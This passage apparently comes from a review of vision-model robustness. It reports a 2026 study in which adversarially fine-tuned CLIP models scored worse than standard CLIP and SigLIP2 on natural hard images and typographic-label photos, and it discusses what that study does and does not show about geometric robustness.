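The most recent evidence on whether pixel defences carry over comes from robust CLIP models, which are CLIP models trained further on adversarial perturbations. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with four standard CLIP models and several newer ones, using images that are difficult for reasons other than computed pixel changes.

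One set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. Robust CLIP labelled 34.2% of these correctly. Another, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else. Robust CLIP scored 31.6%. Standard CLIP scored higher on both sets, even though Jia and colleagues describe the models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures as comparable. SigLIP2, a Google model without this extra adversarial training, did best overall.

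Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on synthetic perturbations doesn't generalise well to natural variation and can make a model worse at handling it. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' results on shifted digits and Gulshad and colleagues' results on warped birds. But Jia and colleagues' tests included no rotations or warps, so they provide only indirect evidence about geometry. A misleading label on an apple tests whether the model relies on the word instead of the fruit, which has little to do with whether it would recognise the apple on its side.
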